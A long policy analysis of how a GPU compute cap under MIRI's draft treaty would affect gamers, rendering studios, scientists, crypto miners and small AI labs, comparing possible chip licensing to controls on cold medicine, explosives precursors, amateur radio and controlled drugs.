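The table compares several kinds of owner with the two best-known limits: the eight H100s that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow, and MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which covers memory as well as speed. The university group has four GPUs because *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use four at one time. The university cluster is Princeton's, which has 300 H100s according to Stanford HAI, an AI institute. The mining farm is one with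 300 graphics cards that police found in the Mexican mountains, according to Benchmark.pl's *Setki kart graficznych ukryte w górach. Trop prowadził do meksykańskiego kartelu* (2026). The model of card in the table is a guess. The rendering studio is an invented example.

| Owner | Hardware | Speed, in H100s | Memory, in H100s | Over the 8-chip limit? | Over the 16-chip limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
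| Gamer | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Hobbyist | 4 RTX 5090s | 0.8 | 1.6 | No | No |
| Hobbyist | 8 RTX 5090s | 1.7 | 3.2 | No | No |
| University group | 4 A100s | 1.3 | 4 | No | No |
| Rendering studio | 50 RTX 5090s | 11 | 20 | Yes | Yes, on memory |
| Mining farm | 300 RTX 3090s | 21 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| University cluster | 300 H100s | 300 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Folding@home in 2020 | 2 million home devices | about 2,400 | unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

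The rows for gaming cards apply only if those cards count as AI chips. If they do, the 300-card mining farm would exceed the 1,280 GB memory limit with almost any model of card, because 4.3 GB per card is enough to pass it.

### Games and hobby machines

Kinghorn (2026), in *Nvidia may be prioritising AI, but it's still the king*, reports that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in a single quarter. If each were as fast as a mid-range RTX 5070, they would together have the computing power of about 780,000 H100s. A per-site compute cap would not cover them as long as they went to separate homes.

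Cloud gaming services can already replace a gaming card for some players by running the game on a remote GPU and sending the picture over the internet. But each button press has to reach the data centre before the player sees its effect, and a delay of 33 milliseconds is about two frames at 60 frames a second. That delay matters in a competitive shooter, though hardly at all in a chess game.

Hobbyists with several cards often use them to run AI models at home. *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an old mining rig with nine mismatched cards and 72 GB of memory in total, less than a single H100 has. It runs a model with 120 billion weights. One card has a very slow connection to the computer, but that connection is busy only 10% of the time. Such a machine would not exceed either limit. Its owner could rent a faster one, but would then have to send private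 questions and files to somebody else's computer.

### Film rendering

To render a realistic frame, software follows rays of light as they bounce around a scene. At 500 rays per pixel, a 4K frame of 8.3 million pixels takes about four billion rays. The rays don't depend on each other, so a GPU can trace many of them at once.

A 90-minute film has 129,600 frames. If each takes ten minutes on one RTX 5090, the whole film takes

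129,600 × 10 minutes = 21,600 hours,

or 900 days. Fifty cards could finish it in 18 days, which is why a fairly small studio might own enough of them to exceed MIRI's memory limit. Simpler styles need much less. Gints Zilbalodis, the director of the Oscar-winning animated film *Flow*, rendered it on his own PC.

Rendering is one of the easiest jobs to move to other hardware. Ordinary processors can do it, and large animation studios relied on them for decades, partly because these processors can use much more memory than a graphics card has. Studios can also rent machines, which don't need fast links between them because each frame is a separate job. The main drawbacks are expense, delay and the risk that an unreleased film leaks.

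### Simulating molecules

Drug researchers use GPUs to simulate how a protein moves and whether a possible medicine would stick to it. The simulation puts the protein in a virtual box of water, perhaps 100,000 atoms in all. It calculates the force on every atom, moves each one slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a millionth of a second takes about 500 million steps. A card that completes 1,500 steps a second would take almost four days to run them.

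Most of this work needs only 32-bit numbers, so gaming cards do it well. The American company D. E. Shaw Research built a series of supercomputers called Anton, whose custom chips simulate molecules much faster than GPUs but are no use for training chatbots. Very few of these machines exist, and most laboratories could not afford to design their own.

Folding@home divides its work among volunteers' devices, which in 2020 were helping to study the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, the project peaked that year at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 2 million devices, fifteen times the power of the largest supercomputer of the time. Gensyn sells pooled computing and so has an interest in such comparisons. Each device contributed about 1.2 trillion FLOP/s on average, roughly 1/800 of the speed of an H100.

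It is unclear whether MIRI's draft would cover a project like Folding@home, whose computers run separate simulations and send the results to the researchers. If that counts as working together over a network, the computers would form a cluster, and governments would have to bring 2 million home computers into declared facilities.

An exemption for volunteer science would also need careful wording. Gensyn mentions Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go that volunteers trained from 2017 to 2021 by having it play more than ten million games against itself. MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes this kind of self-play. Volunteers could therefore be training a neural network through a project that looks to them much like Folding@home.

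A monitored data centre could do Folding@home's work, but at considerable expense, whereas volunteers lend their computers for free. The table's figure of 2,400 H100s is based on the H100's 16-bit speed. At 32 bits, an H100's ordinary cores reach about 67 trillion FLOP/s, so matching Folding@home's 2020 peak would take roughly 36,000 H100s.

### Air, water and other simulations

Fluid dynamics software predicts how air flows over a wing or blood through an artery. It divides the space into millions of small cells and updates the pressure and speed in each one from its neighbours. Halving the width of the cells creates eight times as many and requires time steps half as long, so the work increases sixteenfold. *The GPU Bottleneck in University Research*, by the data-storage company Storj, also lists astrophysics, DNA sequencing and medical imaging among university uses of GPUs.

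Two requirements make large fluid simulations hard to separate from AI. Each chip handles a block of cells and exchanges the values at the block's edges with other chips after every step, so the chips need fast links, as they do for AI training. Many simulations also need 64-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do very slowly. Engineers and climate scientists who want GPUs therefore tend to buy the data-centre chips that a treaty would target. They can use ordinary processors instead, as they did for decades, but they would often wait longer or pay more for electricity.

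Many scientists could use a GPU that adds little to the world's capacity for AI. NVIDIA's P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, has no Tensor Cores. It has about a sixth of an H100's speed in 64-bit arithmetic but only about a fiftieth in 16-bit arithmetic. A manufacturer could make a modern chip with the same balance, but it would need enough customers to pay for the design.

### What remains of GPU mining

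Bitcoin mining machines run the same scrambling formula on slightly different inputs until one of them gets a result below a target, which earns its owner new coins. Their chips do only this. A modern Bitcoin machine tries more than ten thousand times as many inputs per second as a top graphics card, but it cannot train a neural network.

A ceiling on AI chips would therefore not affect Bitcoin miners, even those with warehouses full of equipment. Other parts of MIRI's draft could still affect them. Its export rules cover all chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including modern Bitcoin chips. Member countries could still trade non-AI chips freely with each other, but sales to other countries would need the treaty agency's permission.

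Ethereum was different because ordinary graphics cards could mine it profitably. In September 2022 it began choosing who adds transactions based on how many coins they pledge, which made mining unnecessary. Basis Desk's *What Happened to GPU Mining After Ethereum's Merge?* (2026) says this ended the main source of income for GPU miners, who moved into AI or rendering or sold their equipment. Smaller coins remained, but for several years none came close to replacing Ethereum.

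Then a cryptocurrency called Pearl started a new mining rush in April 2026. Its miners multiply large grids of numbers, the same operation that AI uses. Tom's Hardware reported in *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* that one RTX 5090 could bring in about $33.80 a day, though returns were already falling quickly as more miners joined. Uko (2026) reported in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* that by June the network amounted to 320,000 RTX 3090-class cards and GPU rental prices had risen 38%.

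That many RTX 3090s have a combined speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to about 23,000 H100s. This is 25 times as fast as the largest decentralised training network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, and Pearl reached it in about two months. Its miners didn't have to exchange updates or hold a large model in memory, so the same machines could not simply have trained a frontier model. But Pearl's growth suggests that paying people can bring in a lot of consumer hardware much faster than relying on volunteers.

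Pearl's designers wanted miners to earn coins from multiplications that they were already doing for AI. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found no AI code in the most common mining program, and every machine in the study was multiplying only to earn coins. The study also found that grids of random numbers look different from those in a real AI model, but miners could easily defeat a simple check by generating random numbers with the same distribution as a real model's.

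Inspectors would need to know that a supposed mining farm was not training a model. Pearl's design lets the same multiplication serve both mining and AI, so a farm that earned coins all day could still be doing AI work.

Miners would also be hard to find through the shops that sold them cards. In November 2026 NVIDIA agreed to pay $290 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a lawsuit in which investors accused it of hiding how many of its gaming cards went to miners (Borja, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*). Borja adds that NVIDIA finds it hard to track who buys its cards in shops and why. A government that wanted to exempt gamers but register miners would have the same difficulty.

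Of these uses, mining is probably the one where restrictions would do the least harm, because a cryptocurrency can change its rules so that it no longer needs mining, as Ethereum did. Owners of mining farms would still lose money, since their cards might be worth much less to anyone else.

### The objection from legitimate uses

A computing expert who played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip exports argues that controls this severe could do more harm than good. AI chips have countless uses, unlike uranium, to which supporters of the controls often compare them. Uranium, which governments already control, has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so officials can watch the reactors and leave electricity users alone. The adviser thinks nobody could control AI chips to the proposed degree without intruding heavily on the privacy and freedom of ordinary people and businesses.

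The adviser spent months looking for a technique that would block only the most dangerous work and preserve privacy for nearly everything else, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Whoever ran the controls would also have great power, and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The adviser accepts some export controls and customer checks, but thinks stricter rules carry greater risks.

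The privacy objection is weaker against a limit of 16 H100s than against universal monitoring, because a gamer or a hobbyist with eight cards would have no inspector or monitoring software. MIRI's supporters could also say that the uranium comparison works fairly well for data centres, since officials would watch the building and not everyone who used its services. But officials would have to examine at least some of the customers' work inside. If better algorithms forced the limit down, the objection would apply to many more people.

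Limiting the numerical precision at which chips operate would partly answer the adviser's technical point. MIRI's draft would let officials do this to distinguish AI from other work. An H100 restricted to its ordinary 64-bit units would do about 34 trillion FLOP/s, a twenty-ninth of its 16-bit speed. It could still run a climate model, and nobody would have to inspect the data. An H100 restricted to its ordinary 32-bit units would suit molecular simulation and rendering, but would be fifteen times slower than usual at AI.

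This would not stop someone with enough chips, and it needs a lock that the owner cannot remove. It also would not help games that depend on Tensor Cores. The adviser is therefore right that no known technique separates dangerous work from everything else, but some legitimate uses are much easier to separate from it than others.

### What registered users could still do

Scher and colleagues propose letting owners whose hardware exceeds the limit keep operating under monitoring. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and require the operator to declare each job. They could rerun some of the jobs to check that the results matched. Facilities with military or other secrets could have less intrusive monitoring.

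Inspectors could sensibly check scientific computing by repeating some of the jobs. Repeating 1% of a laboratory's simulations would take little extra computing. Film studios and drug companies would be less willing to accept this, because their jobs are trade secrets. The draft also includes the option of slow links between chips, which would do little harm to a rendering farm but would severely slow a large fluid simulation.

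Owners would have to switch off their chips if officials could not confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work. A Pearl mining farm might fail this test even if it had never trained an AI model.

The draft's precedents include American nuclear plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. That is reasonable for a large data centre, but a studio with 50 graphics cards might have only one employee. For a business that small, remote checks or occasional visits would be more realistic, and moving the cards into a shared facility might be cheaper than either.

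### Small AI laboratories

A cap would restrict film studios and chemists only as a side effect, but it is partly meant to restrict small AI laboratories, because a new training method that needs little compute can spread from a university to everyone else.

Most academic AI researchers work with little hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents typically had one to eight GPUs, usually for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, but larger studies found similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial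 Intelligence Research* (2024) puts the typical need for adapting or running an existing model at four to eight H100s.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, give more recent figures for research on language. The median paper that reported its GPUs used 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about 1.3 H100s. If this growth continued, the median would pass eight H100s in

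ln(7,912 ÷ 1,248) ÷ (ln(1,248 ÷ 91) ÷ 5) ≈ 3.5 years

and 16 H100s in a little under five. A fixed limit that now spares most research groups would therefore catch the typical one around 2030.

Groups that share a building would reach the limit much sooner. If each group owned four 80 GB A100s, four groups would have 1,280 GB between them, and a fifth would put the building over MIRI's limit. Central university clusters are far larger. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users. Most researchers would therefore be using a monitored cluster, even if their own experiments were tiny.

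A monitored cluster could be a good replacement for a private one if researchers could get time on it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time, between 2014 and 2023. One professor in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, at a small American college with no cluster, had only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. Renting is also expensive. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Groups that moved their own chips to a monitored site would pay for hosting rather than the full rental price.

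The training thresholds would affect fewer groups. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long academic machines would take to reproduce Pythia, a family of language models. The largest model they tested has 6.9 billion weights, and its makers trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The run would take 32 days on eight H100s. It would use just over 10²² FLOP, so the group would need approval under MIRI's draft. The version with 1 billion weights would need about a seventh as much computation and no approval. In the survey, 17% of researchers trained models with fewer than 1 billion weights from scratch, while most used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones.

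Losing access to large computers might reduce the influence of academic research less than one would expect. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing power used each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that respondents worried more about talent and data than about computing. However, neither result includes the experiments that people never attempted because they lacked the hardware.

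The research restrictions could hurt small laboratories more than the limit on chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials would ban some research on better training methods, and nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish it. Khandelwal and colleagues cut the GPU time needed to reproduce the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to about a third, using newer hardware and known techniques. That helps universities with small budgets, but a new method that saved a similar amount of GPU time could be the kind of work the treaty is meant to stop.

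Medical tools, robots for specific tasks and other narrow applications would remain legal. Researchers who study how existing models behave could probably continue their work too, but specialists in efficient training might have to change careers. Governments could interview such researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues cite an international centre, founded in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A similar programme would make the treaty less harsh for AI researchers and give them less reason to break it.

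## Licensing chips like other dual-use consumer goods

Even if a compute cap left gamers and small studios alone, regulators would still need a way to detect when someone bought enough graphics cards to break it. Governments already face this problem with dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and dangerous uses. Criminals can make methamphetamine from some cold medicines, and bombs from some of the chemicals in hair bleach and nail polish remover. Most governments still let people buy these products but attach conditions to the sale.

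### What a licence could attach to

The conditions can apply at several points between the factory and the user.

| Point of control | Existing example | For graphics cards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Medicine factories | NVIDIA, AMD and the factories they use | The maker often doesn't know who ends up with the card |
| Seller | Pharmacies | Shops and distributors | One shop can't see another's sales |
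| Buyer | Radio amateurs | Anyone who wants a large system | Officials have to judge people one at a time |
| Device | Cars with number plates | Cards with registered serial numbers | Owners have to report every resale |
| Quantity | Cold medicine | Orders above a set amount of computing power | Buyers can split their orders |

Most real schemes combine several of these. Plan A puts conditions on chip factories, data centres and buyers of AI chips, and the US export rule of January 2026 already requires customer checks for some sales to China. MIRI's draft treaty adds a quantity trigger, under which governments would watch for sales of more than one H100-equivalent. None of them specifies how computer shops would handle sales to customers.

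### Cold medicine and the logbook

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the key ingredient in many recipes for methamphetamine. American shops could sell it without a prescription from 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). Congress at first restricted pseudoephedrine and its close relative ephedrine one form at a time. It regulated bulk powder in 1988, some tablets in 1993 and larger retail sales in 1996, but exempted blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine makers switched to products that were still unregulated.

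Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states moved the controls to the shop counter. Most of them limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The maximum dose on the packet is 0.24 grams a day, so someone who took it every day for a month would need

30 × 0.24 = 7.2 grams,

which is within the limit. Shops had to keep the medicine out of customers' reach, and most states also required buyers to show identification. In 24 states, shops had to keep a logbook. A federal law extended all these rules to the whole country by September 2006.

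The states adopted the rules at different times, so economists could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, or about five a month in an average state. The true fall may have been slightly larger, because some police forces used the logbooks to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. The number of laboratories that could make two to eight ounces at a time fell by 54%. The number of the largest laboratories fell by 22%, which could have been chance. Total production capacity fell by about a quarter.

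People who used the drug were hardly affected. Dobkin and colleagues found no clear change in its price, which had averaged $49 a gram, and no fall in its purity. Arrests and the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not change measurably either. Supply had probably moved elsewhere. From 2004 to 2006, the amount seized at the Mexican border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

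The drop in American methamphetamine laboratories did not last either. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that laboratory incidents rose again after people changed how they acquired pseudoephedrine and made the drug. Some began paying groups of people to buy the legal limit each. Some states went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change drug use much. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* linked similar controls to a larger role for organised crime.

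An earlier operation against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients had much stronger effects. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that after the government acted in mid-1995, the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The study's conclusion, quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*, attributes the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and adds that the benefits were temporary.

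The two episodes suggest that a government gets more from controlling a few suppliers than from keeping records on millions of customers. A logbook for graphics cards would probably stop some careless small operators, but a well-funded laboratory could recruit people to buy cards for it or get them abroad.

Dobkin and colleagues did not measure the burden on people with colds, which went beyond having to sign for medicine. Many manufacturers switched to a different decongestant, phenylephrine, so that shops could keep their products on open shelves. In 2023 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded unanimously that phenylephrine does not work when swallowed.

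### Explosives ingredients and the strength limit

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) controls chemicals that people can use to make explosives. It limits their concentration but not their quantity. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12%. Between 12% and 35%, a private buyer needs a licence, if the country chooses to issue them. Private buyers may not have it above 35%. Nitromethane, which hobbyists burn in model aircraft engines, needs no licence up to 16% and is available at any concentration with one. Countries may not issue private licences for strong ammonium nitrate, or for potassium chlorate and three similar chemicals, because lawmakers thought they had no legitimate private use above the limit.

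Officials who receive an application have to consider:

- whether the applicant really needs the chemical
- whether a weaker version or a substitute would do
- the applicant's background, including any criminal record
- how the applicant would store it

A licence lasts three years at most, the fee may not exceed the cost of processing the application, and an applicant can appeal a refusal. At every sale, the shop checks the buyer's identity and licence, writes the amount bought on the licence, and keeps its records for 18 months. Sellers have 24 hours to report a suspicious customer, such as one who can't explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying with a lot of cash.

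Most evidence on effectiveness comes from an earlier version of the rules, which applied from 2014. Some countries reported fewer police cases involving these chemicals. Some companies stopped selling restricted products altogether, and licensed private buyers in some countries had trouble finding any. Lawmakers concluded that the old rules had helped, but that they varied too much between countries and that criminals could still get the chemicals.

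Two features of the regulation would suit graphics cards. It has a middle tier between free sale and prohibition, so a hobbyist with an unusual project can ask for permission. Officials can also change the strength limits without a new law. They must show that the change would not burden consumers or businesses disproportionately, and the European Parliament and the governments then have two months to object. Computing thresholds go out of date quickly, so a chip law would need a similar way to update its limits.

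The regulation's exemption for businesses would work badly for chips. The European Union lets a farm or factory buy restricted chemicals without a licence if it has a professional need for them. The seller checks the company's identity and purpose, and need not ask again for a year if the orders stay normal. This makes sense for bomb ingredients, because a terrorist is more likely to pose as a private customer than to run a real farm. But the people most likely to train a forbidden AI model work for AI companies, which have a clear professional need for chips. A chip law with the same exemption would require licences from gamers but not from the companies it was meant to control.

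### Amateur radio and the exam

Radio amateurs talk over long distances with powerful transmitters, some of which they build themselves. In the United States, anyone can buy the equipment, but nobody may transmit on the amateur bands without passing an exam or having a licensed operator in charge. The entry-level exam has 35 multiple-choice questions, drawn from a published list, and candidates need 26 correct answers. The government charges $35 for the licence, which lasts ten years. Passing harder exams gives access to more frequencies. Most amateurs may use up to 1,500 watts on most bands, while low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers need no personal licence.

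Amateur radio licensing is the best of the four schemes for hobbyists. Once amateurs pass the exam, they can buy, build or modify almost any transmitter without further approval. More than 700,000 Americans hold these licences. If accelerator licences worked the same way, someone could qualify once and then upgrade their machine every year.

But a licensing exam tests knowledge, which suits radio because most of the harm that radio rules prevent comes from ignorance. The owner of a badly adjusted transmitter may not know that it is interfering with a neighbour's television or an aircraft's radio. An exam would be less useful for chips, because people train large language models deliberately, and someone who planned to do it secretly would probably pass.

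Breaking the radio rules is also easy to notice, because other people can hear the transmission and trace it. Amateurs have to identify themselves on the air and often report those who don't. Training a model on a computer in a spare room is harder to detect, because the heat and large electricity bill it produces could also come from mining cryptocurrency.

Personal licensing can fail when a product becomes very popular, as it did with citizens band (CB) radio in the United States. CB users needed a licence but didn't have to pass an exam. When millions of Americans bought sets in the 1970s, many never applied for a licence, and in 1983 the government stopped requiring individual licences. Many CB users had also been buying amplifiers made for amateur radio to exceed their power limit, so in 1978 the government banned the sale of factory-made amplifiers that covered nearby frequencies. The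 ban took useful equipment away from amateur radio operators who had passed an exam. Requiring a licence for every owner of a fast graphics card could fail in the same way, whereas requiring one only for the few people with dozens of cards would mean far fewer applicants.

### Controlled medicines and the shortages

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on medicines that people can abuse, such as the tranquilliser Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also guard their stock against theft and record each sale in a database that doctors can search. He points out that a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14 and that companies keep developing new versions of stimulants.

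Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, admits that the system is very annoying. Doctors fill in extra forms and argue with pharmacists, patients often miss their medicine because something went wrong, and there are occasional "crippling shortages". But he thinks chip rules would be easier to run, because there are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories and bigger companies own them. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. This estimate is based on guesses. His own was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was 20th to 95th, and an AI model's was 60th to 97th.

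Xanax is a favourable example for this comparison because it is less strictly controlled than a drug like Adderall. Xanax has no production limit, and a doctor can authorise up to five refills. Adderall is in a stricter category, which allows no refills and limits how much companies may make each year. The FDA announced a shortage of Adderall in October 2022, and it lasted for years. The production limit was not the only cause, since officials said that companies had sold only about 70% of what they were allowed to sell in 2022. But each company has its own share of the limit, so a company with unused quota could not automatically make up for one that had used all of its share. A cap on consumer chips with a fixed share for each manufacturer could have the same problem, though tradable permits would reduce it.

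Alexander also says that the rules left most people outside the factories unaffected, which doesn't fit well with his account of the patients. That claim is truer of Plan A, where the regulated customer is a company like Google and the public uses AI through its services without anyone's permission. But someone who wants to own a powerful chip is more like the patient. If the medicine rules applied to them in full, they would need a professional's approval for every purchase.

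Records don't guarantee control either. Between 2006 and 2012, registered American companies supplied about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, many of which fed the opioid epidemic. A federal database recorded the shipments, but officials didn't use the information in time.

### An illustrative scheme for graphics cards

The following scheme is an illustration, and no government or campaign group has proposed it. Its quantity trigger is modeled on the rules for cold medicine, and its licensed tier on those for explosives. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, by TPP or memory, whichever gives the higher figure. Chips with a TPP below 1,000 do not count, so ordinary laptops are exempt.

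| Situation | Limit | In RTX 5090s | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Up to 2 H100-equivalents | 1 to 4 | Free sale |
| Large order | More than 2 | 5 or more | Seller checks and records the buyer |
| Large holding in one place | More than 16 | 38 or more | Owner needs a licence |

Suppose that an animator with a small studio orders ten RTX 5090s, which would cost about $66,000 at November's lowest price.

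1. The shop adds up the order. Ten cards have a TPP of 67,040, or 4.2 H100-equivalents, so the shop has to record the sale but the animator doesn't need a licence.
2. The animator shows identification and a company registration and explains that the cards are for rendering. The shop judges whether this is plausible. If she orders again within a year, it can skip the questions unless the new order is much larger.
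3. The shop sends the ten serial numbers to a national register.
4. Two years later she sells three cards to a student through an online marketplace, which reports the serial numbers. The register shows that the studio now has seven cards. It doesn't record the student's name, because three cards are a small order.
5. The studio wins a big contract and buys 30 more cards, for a total of 37. One more would require a licence. An official would then ask why the studio needs it, whether renting would do, and where the cards will be, and the studio would have to accept some monitoring.

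Registering a purchase is about as much trouble for an honest buyer as opening a bank account. But someone who wanted ten cards could evade the requirement by buying four at one shop, four at another and two at a third. An AI laboratory that wanted 5,000 cards could buy them in 1,250 orders of four, none of which would appear in the register.

The government could close this gap only by recording small orders too, because a shop can't tell that a card is a buyer's fifth without a record of the first four. Pseudoephedrine logbooks work this way. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in one recent quarter, so a complete register would grow by about 50 million entries a year. It would also contain the addresses of people with expensive hardware at home, which would be valuable to burglars.

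One compromise would be to record every sale of the fastest cards, such as those with a TPP above 4,800, and only large orders of slower ones. Most gamers would notice no change, but buyers of an RTX 5090 would have to show identification, as customers of the American chain Micro Center already do. A laboratory could still buy slower cards in small batches without being recorded, but it would need more of them, and they would be less useful for training.

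### Where chips differ from medicines and chemicals

A monthly limit on buying cold pills also limits how many most people have, because they use the pills up. Graphics cards accumulate. Someone who bought four RTX 5090s every 30 days would own 40 after nine months, which is over the 16-chip ceiling, without ever placing a large order. A chip law therefore has to cover what people hold as well as what they buy, and it has to require records to be kept much longer than 18 months, because old cards stay useful.

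Durability also helps inspectors. Unlike a swallowed pill, a graphics card still exists years after the sale, and it has a serial number, so an official can check whether the animator's seven cards are at the location listed in the register. Owners could remove or replace a serial number label, but a number stored in the chip would be harder to change.

Resale makes the register less reliable, because private sellers have little reason to report a sale. The European Union applies its rules on explosives ingredients to any supply, including gifts, and requires online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported in November that two European Parliament committees had backed, by 85 votes to four, a newer and stricter proposal on the ingredients of illegal drugs. It would require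 suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals to register above certain quantities, and marketplaces to check a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live. Similar checks on graphics cards would cover much of the second-hand trade, though not sales between friends.

Rapid improvement is a bigger problem. Hydrogen peroxide of 12% is as dangerous now as it was in 2019, but a fixed amount of computing power can train a better model every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and officials lowered the thresholds to match, the recording threshold of two H100-equivalents would fall below one RTX 5090 after

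ln(2 ÷ 0.423) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.4 years,

and the licence ceiling after about 3.3 years. By then, a scheme designed for the owners of dozens of cards would be a personal licence for gamers, with all the difficulties of CB radio.

Unlike pseudoephedrine, chips can also be used remotely, so a person who can't buy 38 graphics cards can rent the same computing power within minutes. Licensing owners is therefore nearly useless without checks on rental customers. If those checks exist, renting makes the scheme easier to run, because a cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and can cut customers off. Renting also makes a refusal less harsh, since a studio that failed to get a licence could still finish its film on rented chips.

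The strongest argument for licensing advanced chips is that few companies make them. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration disrupted the methamphetamine market by acting against a few chemical suppliers, and the advanced chip industry is even more concentrated. The disruption was temporary because drug makers found other sources. The effect of restricting chips might last for many years, because a new source would need a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars and machines that only one company builds. Licensing a handful of manufacturers and requiring them to report large customers would probably achieve more than checking the identity of everyone who buys a gaming card. It would work only if the countries with chip factories cooperated, since production could otherwise move abroad, as methamphetamine production did.

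### The objection that chips are general-purpose

Critics of Plan A argue that all these comparisons fail because chips are general-purpose. One commenter on Alexander's post calls AI chips "omni-use" because they are improved versions of something billions of people already own. Licensing a medicine affects the people who need it, but licensing computing power could affect anyone who edits videos, studies proteins or plays games. Officials would have to understand all these activities to judge whether an applicant's need was real.

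Another commenter replied that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and enforcing that rule hasn't required a dictatorship. But as a critic answered, apple butter makers don't profit from getting as close to the limit as possible. Chipmakers do profit from selling as much performance as the rules allow, as NVIDIA's cards for China showed.

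The explosives rules are a better reply to the critics, because the chemicals they cover are fairly general-purpose too. Disinfectants, shampoos and printer ink contain weak versions of them. For most of the chemicals, lawmakers found a strength that was still good enough for ordinary purposes but much less useful for making a bomb.

No clear line separates graphics cards for gaming from those useful for AI training, because the features that make a card good at games also help it train AI, and many weaker cards can share one job. But there is currently a wide gap between the number of cards a consumer keeps in one place and the number needed to train a frontier model. Almost nobody needs 38 RTX 5090s at home, and a frontier training run would take more than a million. The exceptions are rendering studios, university laboratories and mining farms, which are few enough that officials could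 consider them individually. The gap will last only while the computing power that governments consider dangerous stays well above what an enthusiast can afford.

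## Hardware people already own, and the laws that protect it

Requiring a licence for new purchases would not cover the GPUs already in homes and small offices. A government that set a compute cap would need to know roughly how many there are, decide what their owners could keep, and perhaps pay for what it took away.

### How much computing power is already in homes

Nobody counts the graphics cards in use, but shipments allow a rough estimate. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) reports that manufacturers shipped 12.0 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2025, and I-Connect007 gives 11.5 million for the fourth. *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than the first. Shipments over those four quarters total about 47 million. At that rate, if a card stays in use for four years,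 roughly 190 million are in use worldwide. This may be too high, since recent forecasts from Peddie's firm for the end of the decade have ranged from 152 million to 193 million.

The game shop Steam surveys its users' computers, which shows what kinds of card people have. In September 2026, Steam (2026) found an RTX 5070 in 5.9% of machines, more than any other card. The RTX 4090 had a share of 0.65% and the RTX 5090 only 0.38%. Weighting each desktop card's 16-bit speed by its share gives an average of about 50 trillion FLOP/s, a twentieth of an H100. The whole stock therefore comes to

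190 million × 50 ÷ 990 ≈ 9.6 million H100-equivalents.

The true figure could easily be half that, because people who don't play games tend to have slower cards. But the estimate leaves out laptops, and Steam's survey misses RTX 5090s in AI servers. The survey's results can also jump from month to month. In September, the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language rose by more than seven percentage points.

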